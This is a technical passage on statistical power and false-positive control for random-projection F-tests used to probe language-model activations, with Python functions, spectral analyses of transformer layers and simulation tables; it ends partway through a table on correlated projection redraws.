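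The inner layer of a transformer's feed-forward blocks seems to have a similarly flat spectrum. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, trained LLaMA-style models with 70, 130 and 250 million parameters and varied the width of that layer. Effective rank grew almost in proportion to width, with fitted powers of 0.87, 1.07 and 0.87. The participation ratio grew much more slowly, with noisy fits giving powers of 0.44, 0.60 and 0.41. They conclude that widening the layer mostly adds directions with little variance. If the spectra follow a power law, the growth of the participation ratio implies a decay exponent of about 0.7 to 0.9. Most probing studies use the activations passed between blocks, whose spectra may differ.

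The exponent may rise again later in training. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Pythia, through training. They measured the last layer's activation at the last token of each text, which is close to what a probing study records. Variance first collapsed onto a few directions. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold, and later the variance concentrated again and the exponent rose. Intermediate layers went through the same phases. Ferbach and colleagues' models may have stopped training before the last phase, since they were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas OLMo-2 7B was trained on more than 500.

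Later training changes the spectrum again. Li, Agrawal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on example answers or on human preferences spread the variance over more directions, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers concentrated it. A base model's spectrum is therefore a poor guide to that of the chat model built from it.

The exponent can differ widely between layers of the same image network. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, trained three networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and computed each layer's covariance from all 50,000 training images. The last layers had exponents of 1.40 (ResNet-20), 1.46 (a convolutional network) and 1.53 (a plain multilayer network), all steep enough for the theorem at 4,096 coordinates. The flattest middle layers had exponents of 0.33, 0.56 and 0.89.

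Together, these measurements put language models in the range where the table's power figures change fastest. The theorem's conditions probably fail for many of their layers, and the test may or may not work well there. A published exponent isn't enough to tell whether it will work well in a particular study, partly because exponents are hard to measure.

### Why a fitted exponent can mislead

Real spectra aren't exact power laws, so the exponent depends on which ranks the fit includes. For the CIFAR-10 images themselves, Paquette and colleagues get an exponent of 1.29 over ranks 1–100 and 1.35 over ranks 11–200. They start the second fit at rank 11 because in trained networks the first few eigenvalues would dominate the fit, and they warn that only exponents from the same window are comparable.

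Their theory gives a more worrying example. They prove that if data have a power-law spectrum with exponent above 1, passing them through a random layer with a polynomial activation function preserves the exponent, apart from a logarithmic factor. Yet for data with an exponent of 1.31 and a layer that squares or cubes its inputs, a fit over ranks 11–200 yields an exponent of 1.06 to 1.17. The logarithmic factor bends the curve enough to move the estimate across the theorem's threshold.

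A small sample distorts the spectrum as well. Four hundred centred activations span at most 399 directions, so at least 3,697 of the 4,096 sample eigenvalues are zero whatever the true spectrum is. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes what happens to the rest when the true spectrum is flat. As Alpay and Kilictas (2026) state it in *Latent Object Permanence*, if the coordinates are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the nonzero sample eigenvalues spread out between

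$$\lambda_\pm = \sigma^2\left(1\pm\sqrt{p/n}\right)^2.$$

With $p = 4{,}096$, $n = 400$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, every true eigenvalue is 1, but the nonzero eigenvalues of the sample covariance run from 4.8 to 17.6 and appear to decay on a log-log plot against rank. A straight line fitted to ranks 11–200 gives an exponent of about 0.2, and one fitted to ranks 200–399 gives about 1, although the true exponent is 0.

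Sampling also lowers both summary measures. The effective rank of $n = 400$ activations can't exceed 399. For normal data, the reciprocal of the participation ratio comes out too large by about $1/(n-1)$, so a true participation ratio of 316 appears as roughly 176, and one of 4,096 as 364. Subtracting $1/(n-1)$ from the reciprocal corrects most of this.

The best remedy is to collect more activations, which is easy because estimating a covariance matrix doesn't require labels. A researcher with 400 labelled prompts can often run the model on several thousand unlabelled ones. These have to be of the same kind as the labelled prompts, because the covariance of all tokens in web text includes variation from everything that distinguishes one word from another, while a probing study may record only the final token of prompts that share a template.

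The function `predicted_power`, given earlier, needs no eigenvalues and works with 400 prompts, but it assumes that the real label resembles its made-up ones.

### Where concepts lie in the spectrum

For image classes the evidence is encouraging. Paquette and colleagues report that in their trained networks the leading eigenvalues carry the ten class means. One would expect this from a network that separates its classes well. Alpay and Kilictas give the relevant algebra: if activations scatter around $m$ group means $c_1,\dots,c_m$ with the same noise variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and group $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the data, the covariance matrix is

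$$\Sigma = \sigma^2 I + \sum_{i=1}^m p_i\,(c_i-\bar c)(c_i-\bar c)^\top,$$

where $\bar c$ is the overall mean. At most $m-1$ eigenvalues exceed $\sigma^2$, so ten classes produce at most nine large ones. A random projection keeps nearly all of a signal in those directions, provided $k$ is comfortably larger than nine.

But these networks were trained to separate exactly these classes. Probing studies usually test for a label that the model wasn't trained to output, and the signal is often weak. A weak signal lies in a leading direction only if the activations already vary a lot along that direction for other reasons. Suppose the two class means differ along one principal direction, where the variance within each class is $v$. The difference raises the total variance there to $(1+s)v$. With a $1/j$ spectrum and $s = 0.25$, that moves the direction from rank 100 to rank 80. Moving it to rank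 10 would take $s = 9$, a separation of six standard deviations between balanced classes, which is easy to detect without a sensitive test.

For language models, the most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Li, Agrawal and colleagues. They removed the leading principal directions from the representations of six models and measured accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions. They then repeated the test, keeping only those directions.

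| Model | Unchanged | Top 50 removed | Only top 50 kept | Only top 10 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.835 | 0.318 | 0.225 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.906 | 0.327 | 0.202 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.308 | 0.155 |

Removing the 50 directions with the most variance changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point in all six models. Keeping only those 50 left accuracy not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. The information the models use to pick the right answer is evidently available outside those directions.

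This result counts against the projected test, but it is only indirect evidence about probing. The experiment measured whether a model could still produce its answer, which may need many directions at once. A test for a yes/no label needs only one direction in which the classes differ. Some labels, such as the language or topic of a prompt, could well lie in the top 50 principal directions even if the answer to a science question does not. None of these spectral studies reports how a typical probe label's explained variance divides among the principal directions.

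Liu, Paquette and Sous interpret their spectra as a head of learned features followed by a tail of features the model has not yet learned. They place the boundary near rank 100 in their 12-layer models and near rank 400 in the 48-layer one. They chose these positions by a rule about model size and didn't look for particular features there. Even if they are right, being a learned feature doesn't guarantee a high enough rank for the test. With a $1/j$ spectrum, 40 mixtures keep 38% of a signal at rank 10, 6% at rank 100 and less than 2% at rank 400.

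### Outlier coordinates

Transformer activations often have a few coordinates with far larger values than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), cited by Liu, Paquette and Sous, call these coordinates "rogue dimensions". Some models also produce extreme values in a few fixed coordinates at particular tokens, typically the first token or punctuation.

Centring removes a coordinate that is large but constant. Without centring, the coordinate adds one large eigenvalue unrelated to variation between prompts. A large coordinate that varies is a problem even after centring. For example, if only some prompts end with a full stop, a coordinate that reaches 1,000 just at full stops can have more variance than all the others combined, although it encodes only punctuation.

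Such a coordinate makes the spectrum look low-dimensional. Jha and Reagen point out that a single large eigenvalue can cap the participation ratio. If one direction holds a share $q$ of the variance, the ratio can't exceed $1/q^2$, so a coordinate with half the variance limits it to 4, however the rest is spread over the other 4,095 coordinates.

An example with two groups of 200 prompts shows what this does to the test. Coordinate 1 has variance 80 and the same mean in both groups. The group means differ by $\delta$ in the remaining 4,095 coordinates, whose covariance matrix within each group is $\Sigma_w$. Overall,

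$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 80 & 0\\ 0 & \Sigma_w+\tfrac14\delta\delta^\top\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the lower block has eigenvalues $1/j$, which sum to about 8.9, and the signal is $s = 0.25$ with equal weights on its principal directions. The outlier then holds 90% of the variance. It lowers the participation ratio from 48 to 1.2 and the effective rank from 431 to 2.5.

The outlier hardly affects the retained signal. Each of the 40 mixtures consists mostly of coordinate 1, but the regression uses all of them together. Subtracting the right multiple of one mixture from each of the others leaves 39 mixtures without the outlier. The outlier therefore uses up one projection, however large it is. The retained share falls from 27.9% to 27.6%, and power falls from about 67% to 66%.

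The real danger is that the researcher believes the spectrum and picks a tiny $k$. Under the simplified conditions, which assume equal weights on all directions including the outlier, this example has an intrinsic dimension of $r = 1$, and the theory's advice would be a $k$ of two or so. With $k = 2$, one mixture goes to cancelling the outlier and the other keeps about 2% of the signal, so power is below 20%. The function `predicted_power` makes the same mistake. Its made-up labels also get 90% of their variance from coordinate 1, so it predicts a power close to 100% at $k = 2$. Changing one line fixes this by giving every coordinate an equal say in the made-up label:

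```
fake = (Xc / Xc.std(axis=0)) @ rng.standard_normal(p)
```

The mixtures still come from the original activations, so the function still describes the test the researcher will run. The researcher has to remove constant coordinates first, because the line divides by their standard deviation, which is zero.

The effect of rescaling the activations themselves to equal variance depends on how the principal directions relate to the coordinates. If each direction in the lower block spreads over many coordinates, those coordinates have similar variances, so rescaling shrinks the outlier and changes little else. The retained share then returns to 28%. If each direction is instead a single coordinate, $\Sigma$ is diagonal, and rescaling makes all 4,096 variances equal. The 40 mixtures then retain 1% of the signal, and power drops to 6%.

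Activations can come close to the diagonal case. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) tracked a transformer that summarises its input in one special token. By epoch 100, the covariance matrix of that token's activations was strongly diagonal, with few correlated groups of coordinates. Before committing to rescaling, it is worth running the corrected `predicted_power` on both the original and rescaled activations. If rescaling lowers the predicted power, adding one projection for each outlier is safer.

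### Planting a signal in the study's own activations

All these calculations rest on assumptions about the spectrum and the signal. A simulation on the study's own activations can replace most of those assumptions. The check below keeps the real activations and invents only the labels, whereas Li and colleagues simulated the activations too. It plants a signal of known strength in chosen directions, runs the test with a fresh projection each time and counts the rejections.

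```
def planted_power(X, V, k, s=0.25, runs=500, seed=2):
    rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
    Z = (X - X.mean(axis=0)) @ V.T
    Z = Z / Z.std(axis=0)
    latent = (np.pi / 2) * s / (1 + s)
    hits = 0
    for i in range(runs):
        score = Z @ rng.standard_normal(Z.shape[1])
        score *= np.sqrt(latent / (1 - latent)) / score.std()
        noisy = score + rng.standard_normal(len(X))
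        y = (noisy > np.median(noisy)).astype(float)
        hits += projected_f_test(X, y, k, seed=10000 + i)[1] < 0.05
    return hits / runs

U = np.linalg.svd(X_extra - X_extra.mean(axis=0),
                  full_matrices=False)[2]
groups = {"leading": U[:10], "middle": U[50:150],
          "trailing": U[1000:]}
```

Each row of `V` is one direction. In each run, the function combines the directions into a score using random weights, adds noise, and labels the upper half of the prompts 1 and the lower half 0. Cutting a normal variable at its median multiplies its squared correlation with the score by $2/\pi$, so the code compensates by making the score explain $\pi/2$ times as much variance before the cut. For $s = 0.25$, the score explains 31% of the variance before the cut and 20% after it. The method works for $s$ up to about 1.7. With 500 runs, the standard error of the rejection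 rate is at most 2.2 percentage points, and setting `s=0` should give a rate near 5%.

The directions should come from separate, unlabelled prompts, called `X_extra` in the code, and the trailing group is only meaningful if there are several thousand of these prompts. Taking the directions from the 400 study prompts makes the test look better than it is, because the leading directions of a small sample partly reflect how those prompts happen to vary. If the true spectrum is flat, 80 mixtures keep 2% of a signal in any direction fixed beforehand, but they appear to keep about 13% of a signal planted along the sample's own first principal direction.

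For a $1/j$ spectrum with 4,096 coordinates, 400 prompts and $s = 0.25$, the approximate formulas predict these rejection rates:

| Signal planted in directions | $k = 40$ | $k = 200$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 98% | 82% |
| 51–150 | 14% | 23% |
| 1,001–4,096 | 5% | 6% |

In this example, no choice of $k$ makes the test sensitive to the middle directions. Increasing $k$ from 40 to 200 raises the detection rate there by nine percentage points but lowers it by sixteen in the leading directions. Adding prompts helps far more. With 1,000 prompts and $k = 200$, the detection rate for directions 51–150 rises from 23% to about 84%. The test remains insensitive to the trailing directions at any realistic sample size.

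A researcher with a probe trained for a related label on another data set can pass its direction as the only row of `V`. This is more informative than the three groups because it uses an example of a concept direction instead of a guess about where concepts lie. The check uses no real labels, so it is also a safe way to choose $k$ and the rescaling.

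## Keeping the false-positive rate right

The projected F-test rejects a true null exactly 5% of the time if the rows are independent and the noise in the labels is normal. Yes/no labels don't have normal noise, and the rows in many probing data sets aren't independent because several come from the same prompt or template. Non-normal noise usually has little effect on the false-positive rate, but dependent rows can make the test reject a true null almost every time.

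### Yes/no labels and extreme rows

The F-statistic depends only on the angle between the vector of centred labels and the subspace that the $k$ mixtures span. Normal noise points the label vector in a completely random direction, so the F-statistic has the same distribution whatever the subspace is. That distribution also holds for any labels if the subspace is completely random instead. Xia, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is the regression F-test doubly robust?*, prove that the F-test is exact when the noise and the regressors are independent and either of them has a distribution that rotation leaves unchanged. Independent rows of normal activations qualify, and the regression may include an intercept. If a yes/no label or a 1-to-10 rating is independent of normal activations, a test at the 5% level therefore has a false-positive rate of exactly 5%.

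Guo and Toulis show both parts of this result in simulations of the projected test, with 10,000 data sets per setting. With 50 observations of 500 variables, normal noise, and regressors with extremely heavy tails (a t-distribution with one degree of freedom), the test rejected a true null 5.0% to 5.2% of the time. When the noise had equally heavy tails, the rate rose to between 13.7% and 17.4%. In separate simulations with normal regressors, lognormal noise, and 40 to 80 observations of 310 to 550 variables, the rate was 4.5% to 5.4%.

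A yes/no label can't have tails that heavy, but a rare one behaves a little like heavy-tailed noise, and then the influence of single rows matters. The *leverage* $h_i$ of row $i$ is the weight of its own label in its fitted value. It is the $i$-th diagonal entry of $H$, the matrix that projects onto the centred mixtures. Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to $k$, so with 400 prompts and $k = 80$ they average 0.2. A row has a leverage close to 1 if its activation is far larger than all the others and points in a direction they don't share.

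In an extreme example from Box and Watson, which Xia and colleagues recount, $k$ rows have leverage 1 and the rest have leverage 0. The F-statistic is then the average squared label in the first group divided by the average squared label in the second. This makes it a test for equal variances, which is notoriously sensitive to non-normal data.

For labels that are independent of the activations, the average $R^2$ is $k/(n-1)$ whatever the leverages are. Its variance is approximately

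$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[2k\left(1-\frac kn\right)+\kappa\sum_{i=1}^n\left(h_i-\frac kn\right)^2\right],\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{\pi(1-\pi)}-6,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of positive labels. The number $\kappa$ is the excess kurtosis of the label, which is 0 for normal noise. If all leverages are equal, the second term vanishes and the variance is right for any label. If they are unequal, the direction of the error depends on $\pi$. For shares between 21% and 79%, $\kappa$ is negative and the test rejects too rarely. For rarer labels it rejects too often.

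Suppose 20 of the 400 prompts have leverage close to 1 and the others share the rest equally. With $k = 80$, the false-positive rate is then about 3% for a balanced label, 9% for a label with 10% positives and 15% for one with 5% positives. For 20 prompts to have leverage this high, they must be extreme in 20 different directions. A single outlier coordinate that is huge on 20 prompts has almost no effect on the false-positive rate, because those prompts share one direction and split a leverage of 1 between them.

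Random mixing makes each mixture look more normally distributed, but it doesn't make the rows similar in size. If one prompt's activation is ten times as long as the others, all 80 of its mixtures tend to be about ten times as large. Dividing each centred row by its length removes most of this problem. This step is legitimate because it uses only the activations, but the test is then for a linear signal in the rescaled activations.

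### The conditions B1 and B2

Li and colleagues extend their power formula to non-normal data under two conditions. When $\beta = 0$, the formula reduces to the nominal level, so under those conditions the false-positive rate approaches 5% in large samples.

B1 concerns the activations. Each is a linear function $x = \Gamma u$ of $m$ underlying factors, with $\Gamma\Gamma^\top = \Sigma$. The factors have mean zero and variance one and are uncorrelated, though not necessarily independent. They must also satisfy three restrictions:

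- For some constants $c, C > 0$, every orthogonal projection $P$ and every $t > C\,\mathrm{rank}(P)$, $\mathbb P(\|Pu\|^2>t)\le Ct^{-1-c}$.
- The eighth moment of $v^\top u$ stays bounded over all vectors $v$ of length one.
- For every symmetric matrix $M$, $\mathrm{Var}(u^\top M u)=O(\mathrm{tr}(M^2))+o(\mathrm{tr}^2(M))$.

B2 requires the noise to be independent of the activations and to have a bounded fourth moment. A yes/no label that is independent of the activations meets B2 as long as its share of positives, $\pi$, doesn't shrink towards zero as the sample grows. The label's standardised fourth moment is $1/(\pi(1-\pi)) - 3$, which is 1 for a balanced label, about 8 for 10% positives and about 98 for 1%.

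The preprint adds "for some $m\le k$" to B1, which must be a misprint for $m \ge k$. The matrix $\Sigma = \Gamma\Gamma^\top$ has rank at most $m$, so $m \le k$ would make its rank at most $k$, but the main text assumes that its rank is greater than $k$. Steinberger, whose theorem the extension builds on, also requires at least as many factors as regressors, which here means $m \ge k$ because the regressors in the projected regression are the $k$ mixtures. The misprint matters for judging whether the condition is realistic, because taken literally it would restrict the theorem to activations that vary in at most $k$ directions.

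Steinberger's theorem also requires the number of tested coefficients, $k$, to grow with the sample size, a condition Li and colleagues omit when they state the theorem. If $k$ is small and fixed, the F-statistic is not close to normal, however many prompts there are.

Activations seem most likely to violate the last of the three restrictions. With $M = I$, it requires the length of the whitened activation to vary little from prompt to prompt, relative to its average. Steinberger shows that factors with independent components and bounded eighth moments qualify, as do many distributions that are symmetric under rotation. Groups of prompts with different average activations can also qualify, but groups with different spreads don't. For example, if half the prompts have twice the variance of the other half in every direction, the relative variation in length never vanishes.

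But the test can still work when B1 is violated. In that last example, with 400 prompts and $k=80$, the leverages are about 0.15 in one half and 0.25 in the other. Even with 10% positives, the false-positive rate is about 5.4% by the variance formula above. Looking at the leverages is more useful than trying to check B1, which describes an infinite sequence of data sets and can't be checked on one.

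### When the mixtures omit real signal

Any signal that the 80 mixtures miss becomes part of the noise. Unless the activations are normally distributed, this added noise may be non-normal or depend on the mixtures, so the F-distribution might no longer apply.

This worry does not apply to the global null. When the labels are independent of the activations, there is no signal for the projection to omit, and the results above hold for any mixtures. If an omitted coordinate carries a linear signal, the global null is false and a rejection is correct. The worry is justified for a narrower claim, such as "the 20 leading principal components predict nothing, whatever the other directions do". It also matters for the power calculations, which treat the lost signal as ordinary noise.

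*Statistical inference with F-statistics when fitting simple models to high-dimensional data* (Leeb and Steinberger, 2019) studies this situation, where the outcome follows a linear model in $d$ variables but the researcher regresses it on $k$ linear combinations of them. The null hypothesis is that the best linear prediction from those $k$ combinations is constant. The data have the form $z = \mu+\Sigma^{1/2}R\tilde z$, where the components of $\tilde z$ are independent and the orthogonal matrix $R$ sets the orientation. For most orientations, the F-statistic approximately follows its usual distribution under the null, and the non-central F-distribution when the signal is weak. This happens because most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look nearly normal, so the omitted part has an average close to zero and a nearly constant variance at every value of the included part.

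"Most orientations" is an assumption about the data. If all directions had equal variance, the random matrix $S$ would make the orientation random. With a steep spectrum, the mixtures always give the most weight to the same leading directions, so the theorem applies only if those directions are typical.

The theorem also requires $n^2/\log d$ to tend to zero. For $n = 50$ and $d = 8{,}192$, this ratio is about 277. With $n$ still at 50, $d$ would need more than 1,000 digits to bring the ratio down to 1, so probing studies can't come close to meeting this condition.

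Their simulations are more encouraging. They used 50 observations and no noise, so the omitted variables produced the entire outcome. For each of 100 random orientations, they simulated 1,000 data sets in which the null was true. The table shows how far, on average, the false-positive rate was from 5%, in percentage points, for a regression on 25 of the $d$ variables. The normal row contains only simulation error, since the test is exact there.

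| Distribution of the components | $d = 50$ | $d = 100$ | $d = 200$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Uniform | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Exponential | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| t, 3 degrees of freedom | 12.3 | 8.2 | 5.5 |
| t, 2 degrees of freedom | 51.8 | 45.7 | 40.7 |

With light tails, the error is already below one percentage point at $d = 200$, which is far outside the range the theorem covers. The F-test is useless for this narrower null hypothesis when the tails are very heavy.

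The test rejected too often for exponential and t-distributed components, and too rarely for uniform and two-valued ones. Leeb and Steinberger couldn't explain this pattern, but a calculation for a single regressor accounts for it. Let $x$ be the regressor and $e$ the omitted part, both scaled to variance one. Averaged over orientations, the covariance between $x^2$ and $e^2$ is $\kappa/(d+2)$, where $\kappa$ is now the excess kurtosis of the components. When $\kappa$ is positive, rows with a large $|x|$ also tend to have large errors, so the estimated slope varies more than the F-test assumes. For exponential components $\kappa = 6$, and with $d = 50$ the slope's variance is about 12% too large. That raises the false-positive rate by 1.3 points to 6.3%, close to the simulated deviation of 1.4 points for one regressor. Uniform and two-valued components have negative $\kappa$, which reverses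 the effect. With thousands of components the covariance is tiny, provided the regressor spreads over many of them.

### Rows that are not independent

Suppose a researcher has 40 prompts, 20 with the label and 20 without, and records the activation at 10 tokens of each. This gives 400 rows, each with its prompt's label. The researcher runs the test with $k = 80$ as if the 400 rows were independent.

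Tokens from one prompt share its topic and wording, so their activations resemble each other. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two tokens of the same prompt, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same in every direction. Averaging 10 tokens then removes less of the variation than averaging 10 independent rows would. The difference between the class averages has $1+9\rho$ times the variance that the F-test expects, and the average F-statistic rises by about the same factor. For normal activations that have nothing to do with the label, this gives:

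| Correlation within a prompt | Average $F$ | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 0.02 | 1.2 | about 25% |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | about 70% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | about 97% |

Real correlations may well exceed 0.1. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the 400 rows collapse to 40 distinct points. A regression with 39 mixtures and an intercept can then fit any labels perfectly.

If the label varies from token to token, the factor is roughly $1+9\rho_x\rho_y$, where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the within-prompt correlations of the activations and the label. The problem disappears only if one of these correlations is zero.

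Paraphrases and templates cause the same problem. If 400 prompts come from 20 templates and each template produces only one class, the prompts are not 400 independent examples, and the test gives too many false positives. When each template produces both classes, the test rejects too rarely. For example, with 200 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the statement is true, and a correlation of 0.5 within pairs, the average $F$ under the null is about 0.5. The test then almost never rejects, and it also misses real signals.

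The simplest remedy is to use one row per independent unit. For the 40 prompts, that means keeping only the last token's activation or averaging over the ten tokens, and running the test with $n = 40$ and a much smaller $k$. For matched pairs, the researcher can subtract one activation from the other and test whether the mean of the 200 differences is zero. The other remedy is to keep all the rows and shuffle the labels in a way that preserves the group structure.

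### Shuffling the labels

Permutation calibration replaces the F-distribution with one computed from the data. The researcher calculates $F$ for the real labels, shuffles the labels many times while keeping the activations and the matrix $S$ fixed, and recalculates $F$ each time. With $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffles with } F \text{ at least as large as the real one}\}}{B+1}.$$

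The permutation test is exact if the labels are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely given the activations. This holds for independent prompts whose labels are unrelated to the activations. The real $F$ and the $B$ values from shuffled labels are then equally likely to come in any order, so the chance that the real $F$ ranks among the top 5% is at most 5%. The argument doesn't assume normality or equal leverages, and it works for any statistic, including the best of several tests. Guo and Toulis prove the general version, which covers shuffling, flipping signs and other operations that leave the distribution of the noise unchanged.

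Their formula counts only shuffles with a strictly larger statistic, which makes the p-value too small when ties occur. They give the average label, which shuffling doesn't change, as an example of a useless statistic. With the strict inequality, it always gets the smallest possible p-value, so the test always rejects. Counting ties, as above, prevents this.

The function below shuffles labels between groups. It needs the imports from the earlier code and gives the same $S$ as `projected_f_test` for the same seed.

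```
def permutation_p(X, y, k, groups=None, runs=1999, seed=0):
    n, p = X.shape
    rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
    M = X @ rng.standard_normal((p, k))
    Q = np.linalg.qr(M - M.mean(axis=0))[0]
    groups = np.arange(n) if groups is None else groups
    _, first, member = np.unique(groups, return_index=True,
                                 return_inverse=True)
    labels = y[first]
    def r2(lab):
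        v = lab[member] - lab[member].mean()
        return np.sum((Q.T @ v) ** 2) / np.sum(v ** 2)
    real = r2(labels)
    hits = sum(r2(rng.permutation(labels)) >= real - 1e-12
               for _ in range(runs))
    return (1 + hits) / (runs + 1)
```

The function compares values of $R^2$, which rank the shuffles in the same order as $F$. It orthogonalises the mixtures once, so each shuffle takes only about $nk$ multiplications, or 32,000 in the running example. The sum of squares of each row of `Q` is that row's leverage.

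For the 40 prompts with 10 tokens each, `groups` holds the prompt numbers. Each shuffle then gives all 10 tokens of a prompt the same label, so the false-positive rate is 5% however correlated those tokens are. Shuffling the 400 rows freely would destroy the dependence that inflates $F$ and give nearly the same wrong answer as the F-distribution. For matched pairs, the valid shuffle swaps the two labels within a pair, which flips the sign of the difference.

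Shuffling labels by group limits how small the p-value can be when there are few groups. With eight templates, four for each class, there are 70 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the two classes leaves $F$ unchanged, so the p-value can't fall below 2/70, or about 0.03, even if we enumerate every assignment. With six templates, three for each class, it can't fall below 0.1, so the test can never reject at the 5% level.

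There is little reason to rely on the F-distribution for a yes/no label without nuisance variables. If the two p-values clearly disagree, the cause is probably unequal leverages or dependent rows.

#### What fails with nuisance variables

The permutation test is no longer exact when the researcher adjusts for something such as prompt length. Under the adjusted null, the label may depend on length, so its orderings are no longer equally likely and shuffling all the labels tests the wrong hypothesis. If length explains 5% of the label's variance and the 80 mixtures encode length almost perfectly, the function above rejects the null about 40% of the time in a sample of 400, although the activations add nothing beyond length.

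Shuffling the residuals from a regression of the labels on length doesn't guarantee the right false-positive rate, because the residuals are estimates of the noise. They are correlated with each other, and for a yes/no label their distributions differ between prompts. A prompt with a predicted chance of 0.9 has a residual of 0.1 or −0.9, while one with a predicted chance of 0.5 has a residual of 0.5 or −0.5. Guo and Toulis prove that a related test, which flips the signs of the residuals, is valid in large samples if no row has excessive leverage and the nuisance variables aren't too strongly correlated. In a simulation with 60 observations, 80 tested variables and two nuisance variables, the test rejected slightly too often even when all the data were normal, though the excess faded as the sample grew to 120.

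If the nuisance variable has few values, the researcher can get an exact test by shuffling labels only among prompts that share the same value. Shuffling within five length bins of 80 prompts each, for example, is exact as long as the chance of a positive label doesn't vary with length inside a bin.

### Unequal noise variance

The F-test assumes that the noise has the same variance in every row. Under the null, the average of its numerator is the leverage-weighted sum of the rows' noise variances, divided by $k$, which is too large if noisy rows also have high leverage. For example, suppose the label is a 1-to-10 rating, and raters disagree more about unusual prompts. Let a quarter of 400 prompts have leverage 0.35 and noise variance 2, and the rest have leverage 0.15 and noise variance 1. With $k = 80$, the average $F$ is about 1.2 instead of 1, and the false-positive rate is roughly a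 quarter.

With a yes/no label and no nuisance variables, if the linear model holds and $\beta = 0$, the chance of a positive label is the same for every activation. The label is therefore independent of the activations, and its variance is constant. Nuisance variables can make the variance unequal. For example, a label that is positive half the time for short prompts and 5% of the time for long ones has a variance of 0.25 for short prompts and under 0.05 for long ones.

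The problem also returns when the two classes have the same average activation but different spreads, so that the linear null is true even though the label and the activations are related. With 40 positive prompts, 360 negative prompts and $k = 80$, if the positive prompts' activations have twice the variance of the negative ones', the average $F$ is about 1.8 and the test rejects more than 90% of the time. If the negative prompts have the larger variance instead, the average is about 0.6 and the test almost never rejects. Shuffling gives the same results because it tests whether the label and the activations are independent, which they are not in either case.

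Equal class sizes nearly remove this error. With 200 prompts in each class and the same difference in spread, the false-positive rate is about 6%. Reducing the 400 prompts to 40 of each class lowers $n$ to 80, but power depends largely on $n$ times the signal strength, which falls only from $36D^2$ to $20D^2$, where $D$ is the separation between the class means. The smaller sample also requires a smaller $k$.

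When balancing isn't possible, or the label is numerical, a different critical value can help. Anatolyev and Sølvsten (2020), in *Testing Many Restrictions Under Heteroskedasticity*, keep the F-statistic but estimate what it should be under the null from the noise variance of each row. For row $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat\sigma_i^2 = y_i\,(y_i - x_i^\top\hat\beta_{-i}),$$

where $\hat\beta_{-i}$ comes from a regression that leaves row $i$ out. The prediction is independent of the noise in $y_i$, so the estimate is right on average. Weighting these estimates by leverage gives the correct centre for the numerator. Its spread depends on products of two noise variances, and estimating those without bias requires leaving out three rows at a time.

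In simulations, the corrected test's false-positive rate stayed almost exactly at the chosen level with samples as small as 100, while the ordinary F-test rejected a true null nearly every time in some configurations. When the ordinary test was also valid, the corrected test had up to about 15 percentage points less power. An R package implements the corrected test. The theory behind the test assumes that the average label is a linear function of the regressors, so it doesn't strictly cover classes that differ in spread. Balancing is the safer remedy in that case.

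The leave-three-out step requires the regression to keep full rank when any three rows are removed, which is impossible with 4,096 coordinates and 400 prompts. Lim, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Inference for High-Dimensional Linear Models*, give this as their reason for building a different test for data with more variables than observations. Their test allows for unequal variance, but it assumes that few coefficients are nonzero. It also requires the number of coefficients tested to be small compared with $n/(s_0\log p)^2$, where $s_0$ is the number of nonzero coefficients. For 400 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, that quantity is about 6 even when $s_0 = 1$, so the test can't be used to test the global null. Random projection avoids the rank problem because the regression on 80 mixtures has only 81 columns, including the intercept, and Anatolyev and Sølvsten's correction applies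 to it directly.

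## Combining projections, layers and token positions

The projected F-test depends on a random matrix, so two researchers with the same data can reach opposite conclusions. In the running example with a $1/j$ spectrum, equal weights and $k = 40$, each researcher's test has 66% power, but the two tests disagree about 35% of the time, by a normal approximation.

A researcher can also redraw the projection matrix until the test rejects. The 64% false-positive rate mentioned earlier for 20 draws is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, which assumes independent tests. The rate for 20 redraws on one data set is lower because they all use the same labels and activations. If the labels happen to line up with the leading directions of the activations, every draw tends to give a small p-value.

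### How strongly redraws agree

Let $u$ be the vector of centred labels scaled to length one, and let $H_1$ and $H_2$ project onto two sets of $k$ mixtures. The two values of $R^2$ are $u^\top H_1u$ and $u^\top H_2u$. With no signal and normal noise, $u$ is equally likely to point in any of the $n-1$ available dimensions, so their correlation is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H_1H_2)-k^2/(n-1)}{k-k^2/(n-1)}.$$

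The trace measures how much the two subspaces overlap. It is $k$ if they coincide and averages $k^2/(n-1)$ if their orientations are random and unrelated. A steep spectrum makes them overlap, because every set of mixtures then consists mainly of the same few directions. Writing $\eta_j$ for the share that a projection keeps of a signal along direction $j$, as before, and $q$ for the sum of the squared shares, the correlation is roughly

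$$\frac{q}{k}\cdot\frac{1-k/n}{1-q/n}.$$

The table applies this to 400 prompts, 4,096 coordinates and $k = 40$. The last column treats the test statistics as jointly normal.

| Eigenvalues | Correlation between redraws | At least one of 20 rejects, no signal |
|---|---|---|
| all equal | 0.01 | 63% |
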